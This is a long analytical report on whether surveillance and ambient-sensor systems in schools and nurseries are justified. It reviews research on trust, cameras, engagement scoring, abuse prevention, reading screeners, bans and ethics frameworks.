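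The evidence on rewards also suggests that cameras might do the most damage when they watch activities children already enjoy. In an earlier experiment by Lepper, Greene and Richard Nisbett, preschoolers who already loved drawing with felt-tip pens became less interested after they drew to win a certificate, but children who received the same certificate as a surprise did not. Researchers have since run more than 100 experiments and still disagree about when rewards do harm. Several found, though, that a reward can reduce interest in something people enjoy and increase it in something they find dull. If surveillance works the same way, a camera would do more harm over building blocks that children enjoy than over a handwriting table that bores them.

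Rajala's own experiment casts doubt on the idea that being watched by a camera is worse than being watched by a person. Participants built models while watched by a person, by a camera, or by neither, and Rajala then secretly observed them during a waiting period. Those who had been watched spent less time with the materials, and the effect was the same for both kinds of surveillance. A teacher who stands over a child's table may therefore discourage the child as much as a camera would.

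The watcher's apparent intention seems to matter too. In 1993 Michael Enzle and Sharon Anderson reported that adults lost interest in an activity when they thought someone was watching to control or evaluate them, but not when the watcher seemed just curious. This fits Baier's account, in which trust depends on what you think the other person wants for you. A teacher who is just curious about a girl's tower may do no harm by watching her build it. But a system that rates her engagement is designed to evaluate her, so a school would be deceiving her if it told her it was only curious.

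### Children who are used to cameras

Michael Birnhack, a law professor at Tel Aviv University, and Lotem Perry-Hazan, an education researcher at the University of Haifa, have studied CCTV in Israeli schools for years. The cameras have no software that rates anyone, so the findings are only a partial guide to ambient systems. *CCTV surveillance in primary schools* (Birnhack, Perry-Hazan and German Ben-Hayun, 2018) draws on interviews at three state schools with 57 children aged 9 to 12 and members of each school's management.

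None of the three schools had discussed the cameras with the children, and most of the children misunderstood them. Because the schools had not explained the cameras, some children came to believe that adults could see and hear them almost everywhere, including in the classrooms and toilets. The actual monitoring was far more limited.

The children had partly come to accept the cameras as a normal part of school but objected to surveillance they considered excessive. They were willing to give up privacy for what they thought was a good reason, such as security. The researchers compare this balancing to the way courts weigh constitutional rights.

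Children's acceptance of cameras is decent evidence that they aren't distressed, but it doesn't show that the cameras aren't hurting them, as a vendor could claim. Some of these children believed that the cameras covered the toilets and presumably kept using the toilets, but that wouldn't make it fine to film children there. Children get used to whatever school is like, and a child who has never had an unmonitored playtime can't compare it with a monitored one.

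However, if complaints count as evidence of harm and a critic attributes every absence of complaint to habit, nothing the children say could count in favour of cameras. A fairer test would look at what they do. Researchers could check whether children in monitored classes confide in their teachers less, or behave worse when a supply teacher takes them somewhere without cameras.

Young children can also be critical of school rules. In another study, Perry-Hazan asked Israeli children aged 7 to 10, from 19 schools, about school discipline. Many treated the rules as normal, as she had expected of pupils so young, but others criticised them as lacking compassion or ignoring what pupils had to say, she told Vukovic in *Global Education Episode 18*.

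Cause and effect are hard to separate because trust also affects how pupils see cameras. For *School Surveillance in Context* (2020), Birnhack and Perry-Hazan interviewed 83 pupils in their last three years of school at 39 Israeli schools. Describing this work, Perry-Hazan says that the effect of cameras depends heavily on how a school uses them and on its general climate. A camera may bother pupils less if they already trust the staff.

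Large American surveys of older pupils have had mixed results. *Surveillance or Safekeeping* (2018) covered 54,350 pupils at 98 middle and high schools in Maryland. Pupils gave lower ratings for safety, fairness and support in schools that used more indoor cameras, according to Safety+Health's *Students feel less safe in schools with indoor security cameras*. Cameras may not be the cause, since schools with more trouble have more reason to buy them. Perry-Hazan told Vukovic that other large American studies found no effect of cameras on misbehaviour or school climate.

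Some Israeli principals used cameras to try to build trust. They told pupils that they could look at the footage after an incident but chose not to because they trusted the pupils. Perry-Hazan thinks this may work if the pupils believe it, but if they don't, it may damage trust more than using the footage would. A principal could avoid that risk by not having the cameras. The gesture would be much harder to make with an ambient system, which rates every child whether or not the principal looks.

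### Teachers under observation

Software that rates five-year-olds' engagement also rates the lesson, and therefore their teacher. Teachers trust their employer, among other things, to interpret their work fairly. For *Caught on camera*, Perry-Hazan and Birnhack (2019) interviewed Israeli teachers who reported that their schools monitored them by CCTV, and principals who did the monitoring. They found that the monitoring demoralised teachers, provoked resistance and worsened their already low social status. Because they chose teachers who had reported monitoring, the study can't establish how common these reactions are.

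For *We Are the Dirty Hands*, Green, Ruth and colleagues (2026) held workshops in which 24 professional carers of older adults discussed an imaginary ambient system in their workplaces. The carers thought that sensors could document difficult working conditions, but could also lead others to misinterpret what they did. A preschool teacher is in much the same position. Footage could prove that her employer had left her alone with 20 children, but it could also make her look violent when she grabbed a boy who was about to run into the road.

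Recording can also help teachers who control its use. The National Education Association, an American teachers' union, accepts that teachers can learn from video of their own lessons, but it worries about the effect of too much surveillance on a school's climate.

Teachers who dislike cameras do not always defend their pupils' privacy, according to *Differential rights consciousness*, Birnhack and Perry-Hazan's study based on 55 interviews with Israeli teachers. Almost all of the teachers considered their own privacy. Some acknowledged pupils' privacy as a separate matter, while others merged it with their own or dismissed it.

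An employer's distrust of teachers can affect how those teachers treat students. Some Chinese universities assess lecturers partly by the "heads-up rate", the share of students in the room who are looking up. At Wuhan University's School of Urban Design, attendance and the heads-up rate make up 30 percent of the assessment of classroom teaching, excluding major achievements, according to a November 2026 report by China Newsweek. Lecturers who finish in the university's bottom ten twice in a row can't lead a course the following term. A teacher at another university, where staff patrol the classes, said that low rates were posted in the department's group chat, which embarrassed whoever had taught the class.

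Some lecturers told a magazine that students might resent being pushed to pay attention and give their lecturers poor ratings. Five-year-olds don't rate their teachers, but if a preschool teacher's appraisal included an engagement score, the teacher would still have a reason to call a boy away from the window where he was happily watching a spider.

### Heads up at Nanjing

In late 2026, a public argument about the heads-up rate centred on Nanjing University. China National Radio reported that students had received a notice that the university would start using a "smart classroom system". A screenshot of the system spread online. China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026) describes it as showing a lecture hall from three cameras, with figures underneath: 159 students expected, 95 present, 70 late, an attendance rate of 59.75 percent and a heads-up rate of 92.63 percent.

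The last figure works out to 88 of the 95 students present, so seven had their heads down. The system reportedly covers 113 rooms, cost about 31 million yuan, and can also track lecturers' movements and flag "sensitive words".

The university responded on 4 November. According to Caixin's *南京大学AI统计课堂“抬头率”争议* (2026), it said that the system no longer counted heads-up rates, and denied a rumour that attendance would affect marks. It also said that the system did not collect facial data or recognise faces during teaching without authorisation. China Newsweek adds that the university still planned to trial attendance counting that term.

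Wu Shuangjian, a commentator for the Chinese outlet Jimu News, questioned the university's denial. He asked whether "no longer" meant the university had been counting until then, and how it would explain the face recognition listed in the system's tender. He also asked whether anyone had explained these functions to students beforehand. The denial could still be true, because a school can have a system with a function it doesn't use, as some Serbian schools said of their cameras.

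The blogger Ye Kefei argued that a university should be a place for "trust-based, non-coercive intellectual exchange between adults". He also thought the measure was absurd, because a student looking down may be reading the textbook and one looking up may be daydreaming. Another writer accepted that attendance and teaching could improve, but thought the university should have consulted staff and students and got their consent.

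The dispute shows how much adults can do about a system they dislike. People who saw the screenshot understood at once what a heads-up rate was and why it might be unfair. They could share the screenshot, compare the university's statement with the tender, and publish their objections. The university had to answer these objections in public, although it is unclear whether it stopped counting because of them, and they did not stop the attendance trial.

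Five-year-olds could do none of this. They couldn't read the dashboard or recognise that the 92.63 percent figure measures the wrong thing. A five-year-old who hated having to look up all morning would probably just fidget, and the software might mark her down for it.

A supporter of sensors could use Ye's complaint that tracking heads belongs in a high school's discipline office, not a university, to argue that it is all right in a primary school. But his argument about measurement applies at any age, and only his argument about trust needs changing for young children. Adults can demand trust because they are already responsible for themselves, while young children need to be trusted a little at a time to become responsible.

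### Winning back parents

Five-year-olds can't contest a monitoring system themselves, so their parents have to, and parents depend on what the school tells them. Schools can misinform parents by mistake. *Privacy, CCTV, and School Surveillance in the Shadow of Imagined Law* (Perry-Hazan and Birnhack, 2016) reports that some Israeli principals thought a law governed school cameras when none existed. One secondary-school principal explained that nobody had raised privacy because the school was following the law. A municipal security chief gave the same reason for keeping parents out of the discussion. The education ministry didn't publish specific rules until May 2015, after the interviews.

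Parents who found this out would have good reason to doubt the school's next letter, even if they still thought the principal meant well, because trust also depends on the principal knowing what she is talking about.

But cameras might also restore parents' trust. If a carer has hurt a child, asking the other parents to trust the nursery is close to insulting, and a camera at least gives them some evidence of how their children are treated. *AI allows parents watch their children online* (Dvir, 2025) reports that Israel's parliament approved live-stream cameras in daycare centres and kindergartens in about 2024. A product called BabyEye uses AI to show parents their own child and blur the rest of the room. This limits how much parents see of other people's children, although the camera still films everyone.

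In Baier's terms, the camera first gives parents verified compliance. Supporters can reasonably hope that trust will follow, because people often check a newcomer's work closely at first and stop once they are satisfied. Whether trust does follow depends on how much parents can learn from footage that shows nothing wrong.

Suppose a father is 95 percent sure that a new carer is gentle, and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that she would be rough if nobody could see her. If a rough carer would always behave in front of a camera, a whole year of clean footage should leave him exactly as sure as before. If half of all rough carers would slip up on camera at least once in a year, his confidence that she is gentle should rise to

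0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.974

or about 97 percent. The footage tells him that his daughter was safe in that room, which is what he most wants to know. It tells him much less about whether the carer would be kind without a camera. He might therefore feel better and still oppose switching it off.

This could be too pessimistic. Parents also learn about staff by chatting at the gate and seeing whether their children run in happily each morning. With cameras in place, frightened parents might keep their children at the nursery long enough to get to know the staff this way. A nursery could test this by setting a date to switch the cameras off and asking parents how much they trust the staff before the cameras arrive, while they are running, and some months after they have gone.

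Nobody seems to have published a study like that, or one that follows young children in monitored and unmonitored classes for several years to compare their trust in their teachers. Lepper and Greene waited two weeks, and the Israeli interviews didn't track the same children over time. Perry-Hazan replied "Actually we don't know" when Vukovic asked her what cameras do to relationships between teachers and students.

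## When monitoring might be justified

The parents of a two-year-old may worry less about trust than about whether an adult is hurting their child, since he can't tell them. Ordinary checks on staff sometimes fail. Eichler (2026), in *Nursery abuser cleared by council-overseen inquiry three years before arrest*, describes a nursery worker who was cleared by an investigation overseen by Camden council in London and later went to prison for abusing young girls.

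Four aims could justify monitoring: protecting children from abuse, finding developmental or reading difficulties early, improving how teachers talk and divide their attention, and keeping rooms safe and healthy. Protection from abuse is the most serious aim, but the evidence that monitoring helps is weakest there. The evidence is probably strongest for monitoring that prompts staff to open windows.

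### Cameras against abuse

South Korea has required cameras in daycare centres since 2015. That January, footage from a centre in Incheon showed a teacher hitting a four-year-old so hard that the girl fell to the floor. The Korea Times (2015) reported that outrage over the footage ended a debate about daycare workers' privacy. The law covered more than 43,000 centres for children aged five and under. *Daycare center with no cameras to be fined* (Kim, 2015) reports that centres had to have at least one camera in each room from 19 September and faced fines of up to 3 million won from 18 December.

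The cameras record without rating anyone. Centres keep the footage for at least 60 days, and parents who suspect abuse or an accident can ask to see it. The centre then has ten days to tell them when and where they can watch it, as The Korea Herald reported.

Cameras expose some abuse. Even before the law, police in Goseong found footage of daycare staff making a child eat food that had fallen on the floor, according to The Korea Herald. Asia Business Daily's *Despite CCTV, Repeated Childcare Center Abuse... What Is the Problem?* reported that cameras captured most of the abuse in a series of cases around the country in 2021. Those recordings are useful evidence, but the cameras did not deter the staff who appear in them.

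It is much harder to tell whether cameras prevent abuse. Ministry figures in Asia Business Daily's *'Beating a Toddler and Dragging Them with a Blanket'* allow a rough comparison with kindergartens, where a different law only recommends cameras.

| Year | Abuse cases, daycare centres | Abuse cases, kindergartens |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 295 | 99 |
| 2015 | 427 | 203 |
| 2016 | 587 | 240 |
| 2017 (provisional) | 815 | 276 |

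The camera requirement only began in late 2015, so 2015 is arguably a better starting point than 2014. From 2015 to 2017, cases rose by 91 percent in daycare centres and by 36 percent in kindergartens. From 2014 to 2017, they rose about 2.8-fold in both, as if the cameras had made no difference.

That gap doesn't mean that cameras made staff more violent. The count rises when a camera catches a teacher hitting a child and falls when a camera deters her, and the totals can't separate the two effects. Parents may also have become quicker to report daycare centres than kindergartens after Incheon. The figures therefore don't show whether cameras prevented a good deal of abuse or none.

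The footage is sometimes missing when parents need it. Korea JoongAng Daily's *With child abuse, CCTV feeds don’t lie* describes a mother in Seoul who found bruises on her two children and reported their centre in May. Officials then discovered that the centre's storage device had broken in April. The district fined the centre 750,000 won, about $634. Directors inspect their own centre's cameras, which makes problems fairly easy to hide, according to Asia Business Daily's *Repeated Cases of Chronic Child Abuse in Childcare Facilities*.

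Cameras also have drawbacks for staff and, through them, for children, who miss out on affection if their teachers are afraid to stroke their hair. One daycare teacher told Asia Business Daily that she had instructions not to touch a child's head, because it might look like abuse.

After a series of abuse allegations, Australia's education ministers commissioned a national assessment of childcare cameras in August 2025 to collect better evidence. The Australian Department of Education said existing research offered "no clear evidence one way or the other". More than 300 services took part, with data collection from April to June 2026. The consultants have delivered their final reports, and ministers were due to consider them in November 2026.

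The assessment may provide information about costs, storage and the views of parents and staff, but it can hardly show whether cameras prevent abuse. South Korea had 815 cases in 2017, about one for every 50 centres. At that rate, 300 centres would have only one or two reported cases in three months, far too few to detect a change.

Australia has also taken measures that don't involve recording children. The Australian Department of Education's *A year of action to strengthen child safety* lists a national register of workers, compulsory safety training that more than 290,000 staff have completed, restrictions on personal phones, and over 1,000 unannounced visits since November 2025. The list doesn't show whether these measures have made children safer, so we can't conclude from it that cameras are unnecessary. But cameras shouldn't replace these measures either. Samantha Page, who runs Early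 Childhood Australia, told RNZ (2025) that a camera in the room doesn't make it acceptable to leave an educator alone with children.

In England, an expert panel considered whether to make cameras compulsory in early-years settings (Department for Education, *Digital devices and CCTV use in early years independent report*, 2026). The government has published guidance for settings that already have cameras and will expand that guidance after a planned pilot (Department for Education, *Using video surveillance in early years settings*, 2026).

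### Reading, teaching and fresh air

The case for finding difficulties early rests on good evidence that early help works better. In 2017 Maureen Lovett and colleagues compared 172 struggling readers who received an intensive reading programme with 47 who didn't. On most basic word-reading skills, children who had the programme in first or second grade gained almost twice as much, relative to the comparison group, as those who had it in third grade. However, the study didn't test a way of finding the children who need such a programme.

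New Mexico has tried to find them with Amira, a program that listens to five- and six-year-olds read aloud. Casap, in *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, reports that it flagged 16.7 percent of first-graders as showing signs of dyslexia, in line with national estimates. The state's previous computer-based screener had flagged 45 percent. If 16.7 percent is the true figure, the share of the old flags that were wrong was at least

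(45 − 16.7) / 45 ≈ 0.63

or 63 percent.

The new figure is encouraging, but a program can flag the right number of children and still pick the wrong ones. Picking one first-grader in six at random would also match the national estimate, but about 83 percent of the picks would be wrong. To find out how accurate Amira is, somebody would have to fully assess a sample of children, including some it hadn't flagged.

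Talk recorders might help to find younger children with difficulties. Li and colleagues suggest that software could pick up early signs of developmental disorders, such as a child vocalising rarely or crying excessively. Their review covers children under three, mostly recorded at home, and presents early detection only as a possibility.

There is better evidence that recording can improve teaching. Dorottya Demszky and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 224 maths and science teachers in Utah, using an app that analyses recorded lessons. Some teachers received automated emails about how often they asked "focusing questions", which prompt pupils to explain their thinking. The emails increased these questions by 20 percent but had no effect on the other teaching practices the researchers measured. The trial covered school teachers generally, not preschool teachers, and asking more focusing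 questions doesn't guarantee that pupils learn more.

A 2008 study by Loes Geelen and colleagues compared ways of getting teachers to ventilate 81 classes in 20 Dutch primary schools, including the use of an air sensor. At the start, carbon dioxide was above 1,000 parts per million, a common sign of stale air, for 64 percent of the school day. Advice alone made little difference. Ventilation improved when the advice came with a device that warned of high carbon dioxide, though carbon dioxide still exceeded that level for more than 40 percent of the day. Ventilation also improved when the advice came with a set of lessons on ventilation instead of the device.

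Fresher air probably helps children work. Pawel Wargocki and colleagues pooled earlier studies in 2020 and estimated that ventilating a room enough to lower carbon dioxide from 2,100 to 900 parts per million would make pupils about 12 percent faster at tests and school tasks, with about 2 percent fewer errors.

### Four questions in order

Proportionality is the requirement that an intrusion serve a legitimate aim, be needed for it, and cost less than it gains. For a school that wants to monitor children, it comes down to four questions:

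1. Is the aim legitimate for a school?
2. Does the system serve that aim?
3. Would something less intrusive do about as well?
4. Is the balance acceptable for the child it affects worst?

The order of the questions matters because a school can stop at the first "no". If a system doesn't detect what it is supposed to detect, nobody needs to decide how much loss of privacy the detection would justify. Parents' signatures can't make up for a "no" either, because consent can prove little when a family depends on the school.

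A child's best interests are what is good for the child overall, including safety, health, learning, privacy and relationships. They matter at each step, but especially when weighing benefits against harms, because an average over the class can hide harm to one child. Suppose a system makes lessons slightly better for 19 children but leads every adult in the school to treat an autistic boy as a problem. The class might gain overall, but it would be hard to argue that the system is in the boy's best interests.

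A school can give weight to its worst-affected child without giving that child a veto. Otherwise it couldn't even hold spelling tests, since every test makes somebody miserable. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that principles should be justifiable to each person they affect, and a school can apply the same idea. It can honestly tell an unhappy speller that she needs to learn to spell and that her teacher has to know which words she can't. It would struggle to give the boy a comparable justification.

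Giving priority to the worst-affected child also provides the best argument for childcare cameras. Without a camera, that child may be one whom an adult is hitting, and a recording that nobody watches is a light burden on the other children by comparison. Critics who use this standard have to consider the children harmed by a lack of monitoring as well as those harmed by monitoring.

Protecting children is a legitimate aim, and cameras serve at least part of it by providing evidence of abuse afterwards. A second adult in the room would often be better because they could intervene, but employing one costs much more, and abusers sometimes fool their colleagues. Recording children too young to report abuse could therefore be proportionate if someone outside the nursery controlled access to the footage, viewed it only when there was a specific suspicion, and made sure the cameras were working.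 The argument is weaker for ten-year-olds, who can usually describe what happened to them, although frightened children often don't.

Even where monitoring might be justified, cameras can't be installed everywhere. The UK's data protection regulator has described cameras in school toilets as "unlikely to be proportionate in most circumstances", according to Education Uncovered's *Parents complain of children having had toileting “accidents” at south London academy*, an article about a secondary school. Yet toilets and nappy-changing rooms are among the places where an adult is most likely to be alone with a child. An abuser can also avoid the cameras. Asia Business Daily's *Parents of Chuncheon Child Abuse Victim Appeal* reported that a kindergarten teacher in Chuncheon, South Korea, allegedly took two children to the staff office and kicked them, and that their parents could not check the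 footage because the cameras in the office and the classroom had no network connection.

Stored footage can also be stolen, which creates a risk even for children who were never in danger from staff. *A UK hack shows Australia needs to be very careful* (Brocki, Phillips and Price, 2025) treats the hacking of a London nursery chain as a warning about childcare cameras. Keeping footage longer gives parents more time to notice something wrong, but it also increases the amount that can be stolen.

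### Three versions of the example class

Suppose the school with 20 five-year-olds is choosing between three systems. The first measures only air quality and noise. The second records talk and gives the teacher private feedback about the class as a whole. The third uses cameras to score each child's engagement.

| Question | Air and noise sensors | Talk recorders | Engagement scores |
|---|---|---|---|
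| Legitimate aim? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the aim is to help children learn |
| Does it work? | Yes, modestly, for air | Yes for teachers' questions, unknown for young children's learning | No good evidence |
| Something less intrusive? | Perhaps, but there is little intrusion to avoid | A visiting coach, or a microphone on the teacher alone | Watching the child, or asking her |
| Acceptable for the worst-affected child? | Yes | Only with strict limits on the audio | No |

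The air sensors pass easily because they reveal nothing about any particular child. A strict reading of the third question might rule out even a carbon dioxide sensor, since the Dutch lessons on ventilation also worked, but that would be unreasonable for such a harmless device. The noise meter needs more care because it contains a microphone, so the school should check that it measures loudness and doesn't store sound. The worst-affected child may be a loud boy whom everyone blames when the warning lamp comes on, but his teacher can deal with that, and nothing goes on his record.

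The talk recorders can pass, depending largely on how the school sets them up. Feedback on how a teacher asks questions mainly requires her own speech, so she can wear the only microphone, though it will still pick up children near her. The worst-affected child is probably one who tells the teacher something private, such as that Dad slept in the car. The teacher therefore needs a pause button, and the software should delete the sound as soon as it has counted her questions. The feedback should also stay private. If the head teacher uses it for appraisals, the system has a different purpose, and the school has to reassess it, starting from the first question.

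If a school deletes classroom audio before anyone hears it, nobody will find signs of abuse in it. By contrast, researchers who make long home recordings warn parents that they must report any such signs they hear, as Li and colleagues explain. A school can't assume that a system it has justified as a teaching aid will also protect children. The features that make the system acceptable for teaching, such as deleting the audio, may make it useless for protection.

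A school can't justify engagement scores by their results, because no published trial seems to have shown that young children learn more, or are happier, when their teacher receives the scores. The scores also repeatedly flag children who look inattentive but aren't. A teacher who wonders whether a child is following the lesson can ask the child a question about it.

Even if the software became perfectly accurate, the system would pass the second question only if teachers could do something useful with the scores. The school would also have to compare it with cheaper ways of achieving the same thing, such as a teaching assistant for an hour a day. A good trial would give the scores to some classes and the extra help to others, with a separate analysis of the children with the lowest scores. If those children did clearly better with the scores and didn't mind being rated, the case against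 the system would be much weaker, though the objections about trust would remain.

### Prohibition, class-level data and safeguards

Some people think schools should not be allowed to decide for themselves whether monitoring is justified. In November 2024 the UN Special Rapporteur on the right to education, an independent expert whose advice isn't binding, recommended that states ban facial recognition in educational institutions. According to Privacy International, which had made a submission and supports a ban, the accompanying report also urged states not to surveil students and staff, physically or online.

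New York State suspended the use of facial recognition in schools in 2020, after the Lockport school district had installed it, and asked a state technology office to study it. The office found that the risks might outweigh the benefits, and warned that false matches might be more common for some groups, including children. It also noted that most school shooters had been current students, whom a system looking for outsiders would presumably not flag. In September 2023, the state's education commissioner, Betty Rosa, banned schools from buying or using facial recognition but let them consider other biometric tools, such as fingerprint readers.

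The best argument for prohibition is that schools are poor judges of their own equipment. A school that has paid for a system will tend to find its purpose legitimate and the alternatives inadequate. In Skellefteå, the school board based its risk assessment on the supplier's description. A ban also means that families don't have to contest the same system at every school. However, a ban on one technology may not prevent the harm people object to. New York's rule on facial recognition, for example, might not stop a school from using numbered badges to rate children as isolated.

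Another position is to allow data about the class but not about individual children. This would permit the air sensors and the talk recorders but rule out the engagement scores, which fits the results above fairly well. It would also make it harder for schools to pass on labels about a child when she changes schools.

But averages can hide the children who most need attention. If a teacher has 40 exchanges an hour with her class of 20, the average is two per child, whether she has two with each child or eight with each of five children and none with the other 15. Software could report the number of children who had no exchanges, without naming them, and the teacher could work out who they were. To count them, though, the software has to tell the children apart, so it collects individual data even if the teacher sees only class-level data. A rule about class-level data should therefore cover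 what the system collects and keeps as well as what the teacher sees.

The most permissive of these positions allows individual monitoring with safeguards, such as a defined purpose, limits on access, early deletion and outside inspection. Its great advantage is that it can help a particular child. A seizure alarm, for example, needs to identify which child may be having a seizure. But safeguards need people to maintain them. South Korea had rules about storing footage, but they didn't help the mother whose children's centre had a broken storage device. Outsiders may also be unable to inspect the software. Li and colleagues note that LENA's algorithms are closed, so researchers can't examine how it works or run it on recordings from other devices.

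### What a ban can cost

Jaime Casap, a former Google executive, argues that broad opposition to AI in schools will deprive children of help. In September 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI, affecting about 600,000 children from preschool to eighth grade. Los Angeles then removed generative AI from pupils' school devices. Neither policy covers a reading screener like Amira, but Casap fears that parents and lawmakers will treat screeners and generative AI alike. New Mexico districts can now opt out of Amira.

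Casap has a point about what happens without such tools. He grew up in a poor Spanish-speaking family, and says that schools sorted children like him by teachers' impressions, leaving no record that anyone could check. If a school stops screening, parents with money can still pay for a private assessment, so a badly designed ban may do the most harm to the children it was supposed to protect.

Casap goes too far when he compares opposition to the screener with refusing a measles vaccine. Strong evidence supports teaching children to read with phonics, but it doesn't show that a particular program identifies the right children. The parents' objections also go beyond AI in general. Santa Fe and Los Alamos paused Amira because parents were concerned that the company was using children's recordings to train commercial products, and 35 state lawmakers asked what happens to the recordings. The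 company could address much of that objection by deleting the recordings once it has scored the test. Casap accepts that vendors should test their software on children with accents and speech differences and publish the results.

The screener also differs from an engagement score. New Mexico originally required it three times a year, not all day, and a child can understand that the computer is listening to her read. Schools already have to identify struggling readers, and a specialist can check the result before anyone treats a child as dyslexic. A ban on engagement scores needn't affect the screener.

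Banning research on engagement scores as well would be harder to justify, because then nobody could find out whether they help. Small trials with willing families could continue under outside supervision while schools waited for the results. Until there is some evidence that the scores help, nobody can identify much that children would lose by waiting.

Lawmakers can limit the harm a ban does by specifying which uses it covers. A ban on rating pupils' engagement or emotions would still let a four-year-old wear a wristband that detects her seizures, whereas a ban on all biometric monitoring of pupils might not. The narrower ban would also still apply if a vendor replaced the camera with another sensor.

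## What ambient-intelligence and learning-analytics ethics recommend

Where no ban applies, a school that wants to monitor its pupils can look for advice in two bodies of ethical writing. One began with ambient intelligence in general and later covered its use in hospitals, while the other began with the data that universities hold about their students. Few of the writers had five-year-olds in mind, so a school has to work out how much of the advice applies to its pupils.

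### From dark scenarios to hospital wards

The EU-funded research project SWAMI (Safeguards in a World of Ambient Intelligence) began in February 2005. The European Commission's advisers had already described how pleasant ambient intelligence could be, and SWAMI's researchers wrote "dark scenarios" about how it could go wrong. According to CORDIS's *The potential dangers of Ambient Intelligence*, they saw threats to privacy, identity, security and trust, and a risk that the digital divide would widen. By trust they meant roughly whether people could rely on the systems to work, which is largely separate from whether a child trusts her teacher.

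SWAMI used a legal distinction between transparency tools and opacity tools. Transparency tools let an organisation process personal data but make it account for how it does so. Opacity tools forbid the processing, so the person stays opaque to the organisation. If the school in the example told parents about the badges and deleted the data every July, it would be using transparency tools. A rule against rating children's isolation would be an opacity tool. SWAMI recommended transparency by default, with some prohibitions on ethical or political grounds. It also thought consulting citizens during development would make new technologies more legitimate.

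That default suits adults who can act on what they learn. A hotel guest who reads that her room tracks her can book another hotel, but parents who read the same about a classroom usually have to send their daughter there anyway. It might make more sense to reverse the default for schools, so that a school may not monitor individual children continuously unless it can make a case for it.

Paul De Hert and four colleagues, drawing on their work for SWAMI, concluded in a 2008 article on legal safeguards that the law at the time did not adequately protect privacy in ambient surroundings, and they proposed ways to fill the gaps. FIDIS, another European research project, saw the same conflict but was more concerned with letting the technology develop. It described principles such as data minimisation and informed consent as "entirely at odds with the vision of Ambient Intelligence", and wanted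 to revise the law to make room for it. That description is too sweeping, since a carbon dioxide sensor can easily comply with data protection law. FIDIS may well be right about a system that rates every child all day, but a school could then just as reasonably give up the system as the principles.

By 2020 real ambient-intelligence systems existed, many of them in hospitals. In *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Ambient Intelligence in Hospitals* (2020), Gerke, Yeung and Cohen considered privacy, consent and liability, and thought hospitals should be "eager to educate patients" about such technology. Flynn explains in *When AI is watching patient care* (2020) that Yeung and her colleagues had trained software to detect whether intensive-care patients were moving about, and used silhouettes instead of full-colour video.

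The article treated staff as a harder question. Employers can generally record people at work if they have a strong enough reason, so it proposed four ethical conditions. The hospital should record only in quasi-public places such as hallways and hospital rooms, aim to improve care, protect privacy and tell the workers. None of these lets a worker refuse. A school that applied the same conditions to its pupils could still put a camera in every classroom.

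Martinez-Martin, Luo and colleagues (2020) write in *Ethical issues in using ambient intelligence in health-care settings* that joining or leaving a study should not affect a patient's care. Patients should know how researchers might use their data later, and they may need reminders that the sensors are running, because people who have agreed to continuous recording tend to forget about it. They also discuss a proposal by Ahonen, one of SWAMI's researchers, and others for a formal risk assessment in which the people affected take part.

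Schools should be wary of following Martinez-Martin and colleagues on consent waivers. American research rules let an ethics board waive consent if a study carries minimal risk, could not practically go ahead without the waiver, and would not affect anyone's rights or welfare. Martinez-Martin and colleagues think many ambient projects would probably count as minimal risk if the main risk is to privacy. A waiver makes some sense in an emergency department, where staff can't stop to explain a study to a patient who needs urgent treatment, but a school has time to talk to parents at the start of the year.

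### Advice written for students

Learning analytics is the collection and analysis of data about learners to improve their learning. In 2013, Sharon Slade and Paul Prinsloo argued that it is a moral practice as well as a technical one. They worried that universities' power over students leaves students vulnerable to labels they can't see and decisions they can't easily contest. They wanted universities to treat students as collaborators, be open about what they collect, and remember that data give an incomplete picture of someone who will change. The last point applies even more to five-year-olds, whose friendships may change within a few months.

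Another of Slade and Prinsloo's principles is that universities must use data. A university that can see a student is about to fail and does nothing has let her down. This argument depends on the data picking out the right people and the institution being able to help them. A vendor could apply it to a school that ignores its lonely five-year-olds, but nobody has shown that isolation ratings lead to better help.

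In 2016, Hendrik Drachsler and Wolfgang Greller turned concerns like these into a checklist called DELICATE. The name is an acronym for its eight steps for institutions: determine why they want the data, explain this, check that collecting the data is legitimate, involve the people concerned, get their consent, anonymise the data as far as possible, use technical safeguards to keep the data secure, and hold external companies to the same rules.

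Some of the questions under these headings would be very useful in the example class. Under "legitimate", the school would have to ask whether it already has enough data, and a teacher's notes on who plays with whom might be enough. Under "technical", the school would need new consent if the analysis changed, so parents who agreed to a vocabulary study would not later find that a vendor had rated their son's anxiety without their consent. The checklist also says that people should be able to opt out without consequences. However, it calls for consent from the people the data describe, and it gives a school little help with getting consent for five-year-olds.

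Lucrezia Crescenzi-Lanna's 2020 review of multimodal learning analytics with young children is much closer to the age group this report covers. Memari and Ruggles, who draw on it in their own review, report that such research has small samples, inconsistent methods and little long-term testing. A later ethical framework for multimodal data, by Haifa Alwahaby and Mutlu Cukurova, drew mostly on interviews with people in higher education. University students are easier to interview about privacy than five-year-olds, but they have less to say about parents consenting on a child's behalf.

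### The Grenoble classroom

The two traditions meet in the Teaching Lab, a classroom full of sensors at Grenoble Alpes University. Laurent, Vaufreydaz and Dessus describe its design in an article that cites both De Hert's work on legal safeguards and the University of Edinburgh's principles for learning analytics. The project has four rules:

1. Anonymise everyone's data at the source.
2. Report on the whole class, never on individuals.
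3. Delay the feedback, and let the research team filter it first.
4. Make no high-stakes decisions.

Under the first rule, software obscures people's identities as it captures the signals. It can still register where people look, how they gesture and when their voices overlap. Under the second, a lecturer might learn that attention dropped after half an hour, but not whose. The third rules out live monitoring. The fourth also stops the project from monitoring staff performance or "student insulation", which presumably means isolation. The Teaching Lab therefore couldn't produce the isolation rating in the example class.

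Laurent and colleagues have a scientific reason for these rules as well as an ethical one. They want to study how people really behave in a lesson, and they expect people to behave more naturally if the system protects them.

The project designed these rules for university students, who are adults. None of the four rules covers how a smart classroom will gather consent, although the article raises the question. An ordinary consent form might fill this gap at a university, but not so easily in a primary school, where the pupils can't validly consent and their parents depend on the school.

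Delayed feedback can also come too late. A teacher who learns in December that half the class was lost in October can plan better lessons for next year, but she can't go back and help those children. For a seizure alarm, any delay defeats the purpose. Memari and Ruggles disagree with the Grenoble team and want feedback to reach teachers fast enough for them to act during the lesson. Each side is probably right about its own purpose. A school that wants to improve its teaching can wait for the results, and waiting makes it harder for anyone to act hastily against a child because of a wrong score.

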